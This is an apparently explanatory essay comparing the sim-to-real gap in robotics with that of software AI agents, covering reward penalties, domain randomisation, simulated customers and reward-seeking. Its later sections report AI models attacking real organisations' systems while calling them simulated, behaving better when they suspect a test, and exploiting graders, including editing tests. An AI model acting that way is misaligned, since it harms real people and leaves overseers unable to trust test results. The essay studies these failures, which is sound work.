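Without the absolute value, negative work would be rewarded. Suppose the motors do +50 joules of work and then −60. The net work is −10 joules, so a penalty on net work becomes a reward of 10. If a real robot ends a bounce at the same height and speed at which it started, its motors can't have absorbed more energy than they supplied. In a simulator, though, a faulty ground contact can supply the other 10 joules, and the robot can collect the reward with every bounce. With the absolute value, the penalty for the same bounce is 50 + 60 = 110.

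| Movement | Work (joules) | Penalty on net work | Penalty on absolute work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounce, correct physics, no losses | +60, then −60 | 0 | −120 |
| Bounce, 10 joules from a contact error | +50, then −60 | +10 | −110 |

Taking the absolute value doesn't remove the error, and the penalty for the faulty bounce is still 10 lower than for a correctly simulated one. But the robot can no longer gain reward by bouncing, because the penalty for standing still is lower than for either bounce.

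The two amounts have to come from successive moments, because Agarwal and colleagues take the absolute value after adding up all the joints. If one leg had +50 and another −60 at the same instant, they would count as only 10. The penalty also applies to legitimate braking, such as when walking down stairs.

Agarwal and colleagues say they used the absolute value in the work penalty to keep the policy from earning reward through inaccurate contact simulation. They don't say whether a policy had done this, and they report no run with a penalty on net work. Their robot succeeded in every real-world trial on stairs and gaps and in 94% of those on stepping stones, but these results are weak evidence about the effect of any single term in the reward.

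### Measuring the robot and tuning the simulator

A more general remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In *system identification*, engineers send commands to the real robot and record how it moves. They then replay the same commands in the simulator and adjust settings such as mass, friction and delay until the two motions match. Finally, they check the result on recordings they didn't use for tuning. Aljalbout and colleagues give a standard measure of the remaining error over T steps:

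E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²

where s(t) is the robot's state at step t.

Making a simulator more accurate can bring large improvements. Maloney and colleagues reduced their motor model's average error from 3.6 degrees to 1.0 by replacing the original model with one based on measurements. In an assembly task that Wong and colleagues cite, a real robot succeeded in 50% of attempts when the simulator had modelled the timing of the robot's movements and in none when it hadn't.

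Sometimes a robot and its simulator provide different quantities, and engineers have to relate them. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), by ByteDance's Seed research group, describes a five-fingered hand that measures the current in its motors but not their torque. The simulator provides torque but not current. The researchers pressed on each finger with a range of forces, in reality and in simulation, and found that both quantities rose roughly in proportion to the force. They then divided each quantity by its maximum, so that a motor drawing half its maximum current gives the policy the same reading, 0.5, as a simulated joint at half its maximum torque.

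Tuning can't supply physics that the simulator leaves out. The fish's fluid model has no vortices, so fitting it to real swimming pushed some of the tail fin's coefficients to more than ten times those of the head. In some early fits, the simulated fish swam backwards. Engineers can train a neural network to correct the remaining errors, but the network also depends on the recorded movements. Even a good fit becomes outdated as parts wear, motors heat up and batteries run down.

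*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty et al., 2026) describes two further problems. Settings tuned for one simulator may not work in another, so switching can take a team too much work. An accurate model can also make learning harder. If a robot doubles in every dimension, the stiffness its joints need rises about sixteenfold but its motors' maximum torque only eightfold, so random exploration soon hits the motors' limits. The researchers, most of them at the humanoid-robot company Apptronik, therefore train one policy in an idealised simulator, then teach a second policy to reproduce its movements in the accurate one.

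### Training in many simulators at once

*Domain randomisation* means varying the simulator's settings during training so that the policy doesn't depend on any one of them. Developers choose a range for each uncertain setting, draw new values for each simulated robot or episode, and train the policy to maximise its average return:

maximise E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ stands for the settings and J for the expected return under them. Agarwal and colleagues varied friction from 0.3 to 1.25, motor strength from 90% to 110%, and the robot's mass from 2 kilograms below normal to 6 above. They also pushed the robot every 15 seconds.

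Varying the simulator's settings can remove an exploit's advantage. Suppose the intended gait scores 100 at any friction, while an exploit scores 150 when friction is above 1.1 and 20 otherwise. With friction fixed at 1.2, the exploit scores higher. If friction varies evenly over Agarwal and colleagues' range, the exploit works only 16% of the time and averages about 40. It would have to work more than 62% of the time to outscore the intended gait.

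Varying the simulator therefore does not correct an error that every version shares. Maloney and colleagues varied their fluid coefficients by 20%, but with any coefficients, the formula gives a high-frequency flutter the same thrust as a low-frequency stroke of equal speed. The theory has similar limits. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that the average loss per step, compared with the best policy for the real environment, shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer. The proof assumes that the real environment belongs to the class of simulators, which must be finite or vary smoothly.

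Wide ranges can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 130 when friction is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while a careful gait always earns 90. Over the same range, the fast gait averages 89, so training favors the careful one, even if the real floor is never slippery. A policy that can estimate friction from its recent movements may avoid some of this loss.

Morgenstein and colleagues say that domain randomisation has fallen out of practice for this reason, and that teams now prefer careful measurement. That claim seems too broad, since Aljalbout and colleagues list randomisation among the most widely used methods and credit it with major results in walking, handling objects and drone racing. The ByteDance researchers combined it with measurement, varying friction, bounciness, motor strength and the play in the gears. With no further training on hardware, their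 robot hand turned a cube through an average of 25.1 consecutive quarter-turns before failing, with a range of 8 to 55 across ten trials. Without touch sensing, the average was 1.1. The researchers never trained a policy without randomisation, so the experiment doesn't show how much randomisation contributed.

Muratore and colleagues combine randomisation with a rule that stops training based on an estimate of how much of the simulated score comes from optimisation bias. They tested the algorithm on two fairly simple physical systems, where the policies worked without further training.

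### Keeping the policy where the simulator is accurate

A simulator only needs to be accurate in the conditions the policy can reach. Maloney and colleagues had measured how their fish swam at one to four strokes per second, so they made the policy control the fish's tail through a program that capped the stroke rate. They then calculated how much of the power in the tail's motion lay below four cycles per second.

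| Control of the tail | Share of power below 4 cycles per second |
|---|---|
| Real fish, during measurement | 92% |
| Simulation, free control | 44% |
| Simulation, free control with a smoothing filter | 93% swimming forwards, 68% reversing |
| Simulation, capped stroke rate | 97% |
| Real fish, capped stroke rate | 62% |

The last figure is low partly because the researchers accidentally set the cap at six strokes per second on the real fish. The fish still came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 fixed targets in an outdoor pool, and of 5 of 8 when the researchers disturbed it. The simulated policies can be compared only roughly, because each trained with a different fluid and motor model. The cap also rules out any fast stroke that would have worked in real water.

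The ByteDance researchers changed the simulated hand's starting position to remove one opportunity to exploit errors in the physics. When hands learned to pick objects up from a table, they often exploited unrealistic friction, for example by holding an object in a precarious two-finger pinch. The researchers instead turned the hand palm up and dropped objects into it. This encouraged the hand to wrap its fingers around the object, and it removed the need to reach for the object, a stage when policies could exploit the physics. The researchers don't report how often either arrangement produced bad grips.

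### Practising on the real robot

Developers can also continue training the simulated policy on hardware, updating it from the real robot's attempts. The physics is correct by definition, but practice is slow. Agarwal and colleagues' first stage of training used 15 billion samples and took 13 hours in simulation. At 50 decisions per second, a single real robot would need about nine and a half years to collect that many. Fine-tuning needs far less practice because the policy already works to some extent, but someone still has to supervise the robot, reset the task and repair any damage. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a reward used in simulation may rely on information that a real robot lacks, such as exact collisions, so developers may need a different reward for the hardware.

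Real hardware has accidental features too, and the solutions a search finds can depend on them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved directly on a physical chip. The circuit told two signals apart perfectly, but it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip and worked only at the laboratory's temperature. A policy fine-tuned on one robot might likewise do worse on another of the same model.

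An alternative that requires less time on the real robot is to use it only for testing, then correct the simulator and retrain. Agarwal and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of their approach that, when the robot fails on real terrain unlike anything in the simulator, engineers have to recreate the situation in simulation and retrain. They can do this only after they have seen the failure.

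## Do software agents face the same gap between training and the real world?

Software agents also train in simplified copies of the systems they will later work on. A training environment for customer service might contain a shop's database, some tools for changing it, and a language model that plays the customer. In a real shop, connections fail, two tools do almost the same job, and customers forget their order numbers. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers are treating such problems as new although roboticists have studied them for years.

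### Four kinds of mismatch

Liu and colleagues measure the gap the same way Wong and colleagues do for robots, by subtracting the real score from the simulated one. They sort the causes of the gap by four parts of a reinforcement learning task: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds (the *transition*), and what earns reward.

| Mismatch | Robot | Software agent |
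|---|---|---|
| Observation | The hand measures motor current, but the simulator provides torque | The user writes in Chinese, but the tool accepts only English values |
| Action | Motors follow commands late or imprecisely | Several tools have similar names or functions |
| Transition | The simulated water has no vortices | A tool times out or returns half of its data |
| Reward | The simulated reward uses exact collisions, which a real robot can't measure | The score counts correct answers but ignores delays and fees |

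They propose tests that disturb one part at a time. A tester might misspell a request, add a decoy tool with the right name but an empty description, or make the first call fail to see whether the agent tries again. To test the reward, the tester could offer two tools that do the same job at different prices.

Liu and colleagues' most detailed example is about language. Suppose a customer asks in Chinese for a flight to Beijing. The agent understands the request and picks the right booking tool, but enters the destination in Chinese characters, which the tool rejects. They reprint error rates from a separate study of tool calls in four languages.

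| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

GPT-5's error rate was roughly twice as high in Chinese as in English, and Qwen's was more than eight times as high. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi, although they had presumably seen far less Igbo text. If poor comprehension were the main problem, Igbo should have produced the most errors. Perhaps fewer of the copied values broke the tools' rules because Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, but the error rates alone aren't enough to confirm that.

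These errors resemble the two-armed robot's trouble with a soft cardboard box. The agent meets conditions that were underrepresented in its training, and nothing suggests that it earned reward through a mistake in its environment. The same is true of most mismatches on the list. The exception is the mismatch in reward, since an agent that isn't penalized in training for using slow or expensive tools has no reason to avoid them.

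Liu and colleagues again turn to robotics for remedies. Developers could make timeouts and other faults more frequent as training goes on, reward an agent for recovering from a failed call, block invalid calls before they run, or learn a correction that makes the simulator's tidy responses more realistic. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test any of these remedies. It also leaves open whether larger models would close the gaps without special training. Liu and colleagues list potential-based shaping as a classical remedy for mismatches in reward, but this looks misplaced because such shaping leaves the same policies optimal, so it can't repair a reward that ignores cost.

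### Simulated customers

Customers are harder to simulate than timeouts. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replacing the simulated users in a benchmark, τ-bench, with 451 people. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or a shop, and a program checks the database at the end. The people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

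The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse than with people when the simulator was one of four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing, not realism. One of the four sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

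The simulators made the work easier. A typical one gave its full name, email address, order number and order date in its first message, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained more when the conversation went badly, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

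Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the differences in success rate across the levels. Even between groups of people, the average difference was 8.1 points, compared with 9.6 to 22 points between simulators and people in the main comparison. GPT-4o, the simulator with the smallest difference, still wrote very little like a person. It scored 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, while people scored 87.4. A simulator can therefore produce roughly the right success rate without behaving like a customer.

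More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and instructions didn't help much. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers had behaved, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the average difference in success rate grew from 18 points to 29. They describe this as a small initial experiment, with only 50 tasks.

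The benchmark's reward had little to do with what people thought of the service. τ-bench gives 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one, and 0 otherwise. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures count partial success as falling short, people were slightly more likely to report success when the agent had failed the benchmark (70.6%) than when it had passed (67%). Their ratings of efficiency and human-likeness were also nearly the same for both groups of conversations.

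One reason is that an exact match rejects other acceptable outcomes. For example, a customer may be happy with a different flight, but the program gives the agent no reward. This doesn't make customers' opinions the right reward, since a customer may be happy with a refund that company rules forbid. The people in the study were only playing customers, so they lost nothing if the agent booked the wrong flight. Zhou and colleagues add that later audits found faults in the tasks and rewards of this version of τ-bench, which may affect the exact figures.

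Having a simulated customer rate the service would introduce a different error. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall quality, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task.

The study tested a finished agent, so its figures measure inflation in test scores, not the effects of training. Training on such simulators could plausibly widen the gap, because if the simulated customers always supply the order number, the agent gets no reward for learning to ask for it.

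### An agent that can recognise a simulation

The comparison with robotics becomes less useful once an agent can consider whether its surroundings are real. The brick-stacking arm may move differently if a real brick slips, but nothing in its inputs or training gives it a concept of being simulated. A language model has been trained on text about simulations, benchmarks and safety tests, and can reason about whether it is in one.

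This creates another way for behaviour in tests and in the real world to differ. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction c of attempts when it thinks the setting is simulated, and in a fraction d when it thinks the setting is real. Let q_test and q_real be how often it thinks "simulated" in tests and in real use. If nothing else differs, then

misconduct in tests − misconduct in real use = (q_test − q_real)(c − d)

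For example, a model might misbehave 5% of the time when it suspects a simulation and 30% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a simulation in 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks, testers will see it misbehave in 7.5% of attempts and users in 27.5%. A model that is more careless in simulations looks worse in tests than in ordinary use, but becomes dangerous when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

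A visible difference between the simulator and the real world matters for a robot only if it affects the robot's sensors or movements. A language model could also behave differently because of a detail with no bearing on the task, such as an invented company name, because the detail suggests that it is being tested.

### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe.

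The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements as a sign that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

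Several experiments led to this change of view. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies rated 79% of the pieces as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described incoming evidence as real after only 1% of its actions, called it simulated after 72%, and did not address whether it was real after 27%. The model could evidently identify real systems, but it interpreted the same evidence differently during the task.

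Anthropic also replayed the incident with different evidence, starting from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. With added signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment about 45% of the time. In the formula's terms, c and d were almost equal, so the change in the model's stated belief did not change its behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

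The model's own earlier actions also seem to have influenced it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. If it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic replayed only parts of the incident, another Claude model invented some of the responses, and language models graded many of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the exact rates.

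Two other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 realised its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often in replays with clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided it was using a complete replica. It later noticed its mistake and stopped, but in most replays it carried on.

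A separate incident suggests that the problem goes beyond one faulty set-up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI researchers then recreated the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

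The evidence doesn't establish that the reward used in training is to blame, although a model that practises attacks only on fictional companies never learns from harming a real one. Anthropic found biased reasoning of this kind in records from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training progressed, and the company could not identify a single cause. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show what they would do on a real system.

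Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. That seems sensible after these incidents, because the model may be wrong, and what it writes may have no effect on what it does next.

### Models that suspect a test

The opposite mistake is to trust good behaviour from a model that knows it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of attempts at one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning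 after being told that a monitor was watching.

The 96% figure counts how often the model raised the question, not how often it concluded that it was in a test or whether it then behaved differently. Anthropic has published another figure that comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. It used tools that read a model's internal activity and had another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

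To find out, a researcher has to change what the model believes and keep everything else the same. Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), describes a small experiment of this kind. Peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the sentence, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

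So for Fable 5.2 in this task, c was far below d, whereas a simulation would be an excuse if c were far above d. But the experiment took only a couple of days and used a sentence chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier tests, and the author calls the findings very tentative. They are still better evidence about behaviour than the 96% figure, because the added sentence was the only difference between the two conditions.

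A roboticist can expect a more accurate simulator to narrow the gap between simulated and real performance. For a language model, a more realistic test should help if it makes the model less likely to treat it as a test, but realism also removes clues the model could use to recognize that a target is harmless. The Mythos 5 incidents happened on real systems that contained plenty of evidence that they were real, so realism alone would not have prevented them.

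### Does variety help?

Domain randomisation worked for robots when it removed the advantage of exploits that depended on one particular setting. Developers of software agents can likewise vary timeouts, tool names, languages and customers' tempers. Li and colleagues describe using a wider range of environments to push agents towards more general skills. They also report that developers have well-established ways to check an environment's correctness, but that research on measuring its diversity and realism lags behind.

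This makes it harder to choose what to vary. An engineer can measure the friction of several floors and randomise around the results. Zhou and colleagues' study begins to measure customers in the same way, but they warn that their participants represent one mostly English-speaking American population. A developer who randomises every simulated customer's name and mood might still have them all remember their order numbers, when some real customers would not.

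In one favourable result, Anthropic found that adding more alignment training environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. However, if those environments rewarded the conduct Anthropic wanted, the improvement may have come from their content rather than the added variety.

Variety also can't teach an agent to ignore something that all the environments share, such as the faulty thrust formula in the robotic fish's simulator. The training environments of software agents all have a grader that decides what earns reward, so an agent that works out what the grader accepts can use that knowledge in all of them.

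An agent that can tell environments apart can even keep its exploits. In the earlier friction example, a robot that could sense the floor might use the exploit only when friction was high, averaging about 108 compared with 100 for the intended gait. Language models are much better than most robot policies at recognising which environment they are in.

### How varied training might favour reward-seeking

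In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Related work helps to explain how a trait can spread at all when nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, it is

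Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies that attempt's probability, and a bar marks an average. The trait spreads if training tends to favor attempts that show it. Suppose 20% of attempts include a boast, and training multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.1 on average and the probability of the rest by 0.975. The average factor is 1, the covariance is 0.02, and the share of attempts with a boast rises to 22% after one update. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward boasting, as long as boastful attempts succeed more often. Soubki and colleagues checked such estimates against language models trained with GRPO and found that the estimates closely tracked the actual changes.

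An invented example shows why variety could matter. Suppose a habit helps in only one environment, while a general strategy helps in every environment but half as much. Each starts out in 1% of attempts. Training only in that one environment multiplies the odds of the habit by 400 and the odds of the general strategy by 20, the square root of 400. If the same amount of training is divided among ten environments, each with its own habit, the odds of the general strategy still grow by a factor of 20, but each habit gets a tenth of the practice and its odds grow by a factor of only 1.8.

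| Training | Habit useful in one environment | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 80% | 17% |
| Ten environments, same total practice | 1.8% in each | 17% |

In this calculation, variety in the training environments lets the general strategy prevail by limiting the competing habits, not by making the strategy more common. The calculation assumes that whatever the model learns about the strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others.

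The general strategy an agent learns could be a good one, because reading the request carefully and doing what it asks also works in many environments. If every grader were perfect, this strategy would earn as much reward as reward-seeking, and reward alone could not favor either. Reward-seeking earns more wherever a grader accepts something the designer didn't want, such as when an agent can edit the tests used to grade its work.

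### Prediction and measurement

The measurements come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), in which Højmark and colleagues ran the experiment on o3's conflicting beliefs that Rogero describes. They compared versions of o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and later versions sided with the grader more often. They looked at features of code that are quick to check, including whether a model used list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. They studied only coding because coding tasks usually contain clear clues about what earns reward, such as unit tests, and because AI companies train their models on them extensively. The researchers expected reward-seeking to be strongest where training had been most intensive, and they caution that a model may behave differently in other settings.

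These results show that reward-seeking in coding grew over one training run, but not that variety caused the growth, because later versions had also had more training of every kind. Testing the prediction would require training several copies of the same model with the same amount of computation but on different numbers of environments, then measuring them in the same way. Until someone runs that comparison, the claim that varied training favours reward-seeking is a prediction from a model of training. For robots, by contrast, some policies trained under randomisation have worked on hardware, though how much randomisation contributed is often uncertain.

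Developers could try to keep the benefits of variety by adding environments that penalize reward-seeking. Suppose an agent gains 0.2 points by exploiting faulty graders in one environment in ten, an average of 0.02 per attempt. Hidden checks that take away 0.5 points in one environment in twenty would subtract an average of 0.025, so the strategy would lose points overall. But this works only while the agent can't tell which environments contain the checks. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments built as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have exploitable flaws.

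## What do physical limits do for robots that software agents lack?

Rewriting a test takes a coding agent almost no time or energy. A robot's movements take time, use energy and strain its motors, and a bad enough movement breaks the machine. On real hardware, these physical limits rule out many strange solutions, but a simulated robot can slam its feet into the ground a million times without wearing out. Roboticists who train in simulation therefore have to build the limits into the training, usually as penalties in the reward function.

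### From a speed command to a list of penalties

Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, first rewarded the humanoid robot Digit only for matching the speed and direction that an operator asked for. In simulation, it learned to hop with both feet together. Hopping matched the commands, so nothing in the reward favored walking. The researchers fixed this by adding 1 point for every time step at which exactly one foot was on the ground, or had been within the last 0.2 seconds.

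Standing needed a different rule because rewarding the robot for keeping both feet down would have penalised the quick step it needs to recover from a push. Van Marum and colleagues therefore give the point at every timestep when the command is to stand, whatever the feet are doing. Most of the other reward terms already favour standing still on two feet.

Reward functions for walking are often much longer. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) uses five rewards and 14 penalties for a four-legged Unitree Go1. Some of the penalties address earlier failures, in which policies pushed joints to their limits for a single time step or scraped the robot's calves along the ground when it walked backwards. The penalty on foot force encourages softer landings, which lower the risk of damage.

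| Term | Weight | Example per step |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded linear speed | 5 | Up to +5 |
| Joint beyond its position limit | −100 | −100 for one joint |
| Thigh touching something | −10 | −10 for one thigh |
| Force on the feet, squared | −0.00002 | −0.2 at 100 newtons, −1.8 at 300 |
| Change from the previous action | −1.5 | −0.15 for a change of 0.1 |

The penalty for a joint exceeding its limit for one step cancels the speed reward from 20 perfect steps. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz report no runs that isolate a single penalty, so their results don't show which of the 14 penalties the robot needed.

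### When standing still costs less

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, gave the four-legged robot ANYmal six seconds to reach a target up to five metres away. The robot earned the task reward only in the last second, for being close to the target. It lost points throughout the attempt for torque, collisions, jerky commands and hard footfalls. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

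Moving incurred a larger penalty than standing, but that alone doesn't explain the delay, because the robot had to cover the distance anyway. Rudin and colleagues attribute the delay to the discount factor, which makes later penalties count for less. As a hypothetical example of the size of the effect, suppose the robot takes 50 steps per second, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot has five seconds to arrive. It can walk slowly for all five seconds at 0.3 penalty points per step, walk normally for two seconds at 1 point per step, or run for one second at 2.5 points per step.

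| Plan | Total penalty | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Walk slowly for five seconds | 75 | 27.6 |
| Walk at once, then stand at the target | 100 | 63.4 |
| Stand for three seconds, then walk | 100 | 14.0 |
| Stand for four seconds, then run | 125 | 13.2 |

The task reward is the same for all four plans, so training favours the late run, even though it has the highest total penalty and would be the hardest on a real robot.

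Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 points per step of standing would be enough to make the slow walk the best of the four plans. A robot moving at 0.11 metres per second would escape the penalty, though they don't report one that did. The design was still worth repairing, because letting the robot choose its own speed along the way allowed it to reliably cross gaps of 1.2 metres, compared with 0.15 metres for a robot trained to hold a commanded speed.

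A penalty that is too large can stop a robot from attempting the task. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) deliberately raised the collision penalty in a task where a robot arm has to press a button. An existing method that trains several policies to do the task in different ways then produced policies that never touched the button and had returns near zero.

Suppose pressing the button earns 10 points, each collision costs c, and staying away earns nothing. A half-trained arm that succeeds in 20% of attempts and has three collisions per attempt gains by trying only if

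0.2 × 10 > 3c

or when c is below about 0.67. A skilled arm that succeeds 95% of the time with 0.2 collisions per attempt gains as long as c is below 47.5. With any penalty between those figures, pressing the button is best for an expert, but a beginner learns to keep away and never becomes one.

Braun and colleagues' own method first searches over whole movements, then trains the policies partly on the best ones it found. With the same high penalty, all of its policies pressed the button. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces some penalties gradually. Its four-legged robot initially loses nothing for misplacing a foot, and the penalty grows as the robot masters harder levels. A limit on foot speed starts only after a certain level. To discourage waiting, *GeCCo* ends the episode if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds, which also ends the bonus the robot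 earns for staying in it.

### Limits instead of prices

A penalty works like a price, so training accepts a violation whenever the violation earns more than it costs. *Constrained optimisation* instead keeps the limits separate from the reward:

maximise J(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every limit k

Here J is the expected return, Cₖ measures how much of an unwanted behavior policy π produces, and dₖ is the amount the designer will tolerate. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking robots with three rewards and 11 constraints. Some constraints limit how often something happens, such as a thigh hitting the ground, and others limit an average, such as the speed at which the feet slip. The algorithm adds a term that falls steeply as the policy approaches a limit and is almost flat further away, so a policy well within its limits gains little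 by becoming more cautious. Since an untrained robot breaks many limits, the algorithm starts with looser ones and tightens them as the robot improves.

Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simple trotting task. An engineer had to get rid of unwanted body contact and foot slip, then produce the right gait.

| | Penalties | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of tuning | 9 | 3 |
| Speed reward | 0.87 | 0.92 |
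| Foot slip (metres per second) | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mismatch with the desired gait | 0.03 | 0.024 |

With penalties, the engineer tried weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 before the body contact stopped. A weight of 10,000 on slipping then made the robot worse at its task, and a later penalty for the wrong gait increased slipping again. With constraints, the engineer could set the limit on slipping directly at 0.1 metres per second. This is a single scenario from the method's inventors, so it illustrates the difference but is weak evidence of its size.

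Their test on seven robots, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms, is stronger evidence. Between robots, they changed only one reward weight and some limits that depended on size or shape. A 12-term reward they had tuned for one robot worked poorly on another without retuning. But the constraints didn't make the original robot track commands better. When both methods used the same kind of speed reward, their tracking errors were almost equal, at 0.367 and 0.359.

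A simpler way to enforce a limit is to end the episode when the robot breaks it. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", found that a strict version of this rule taught their four-legged robot nothing. At the start of training the robot probably broke some limit at every step, so it never earned anything to learn from. They replaced the strict rule with a graded one, in which a violation reduces all later rewards by a fraction δ that grows with its severity:

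later rewards × (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.25 and the robot could still earn 100 points, one violation reduces that to 75, and ten in a row reduce it to about 6. For most limits, the largest possible δ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. A few dangerous events, such as the body hitting the ground, can end the rewards entirely.

| Training method | Reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
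| Strict termination | 0 | Not applicable |
| An earlier constraint method | 593.2 | 8% |
| Graded termination | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The loss depends on how much reward the robot could still earn, so doubling the task reward also doubles the loss. A fixed penalty would become half as large relative to the task reward. The method needs rewards that are never negative, because a robot whose future rewards add up to less than zero would score higher by ending the episode. In the Island Navigation puzzle, where every step subtracted a point, language models learned to walk into the water, possibly for the same reason.

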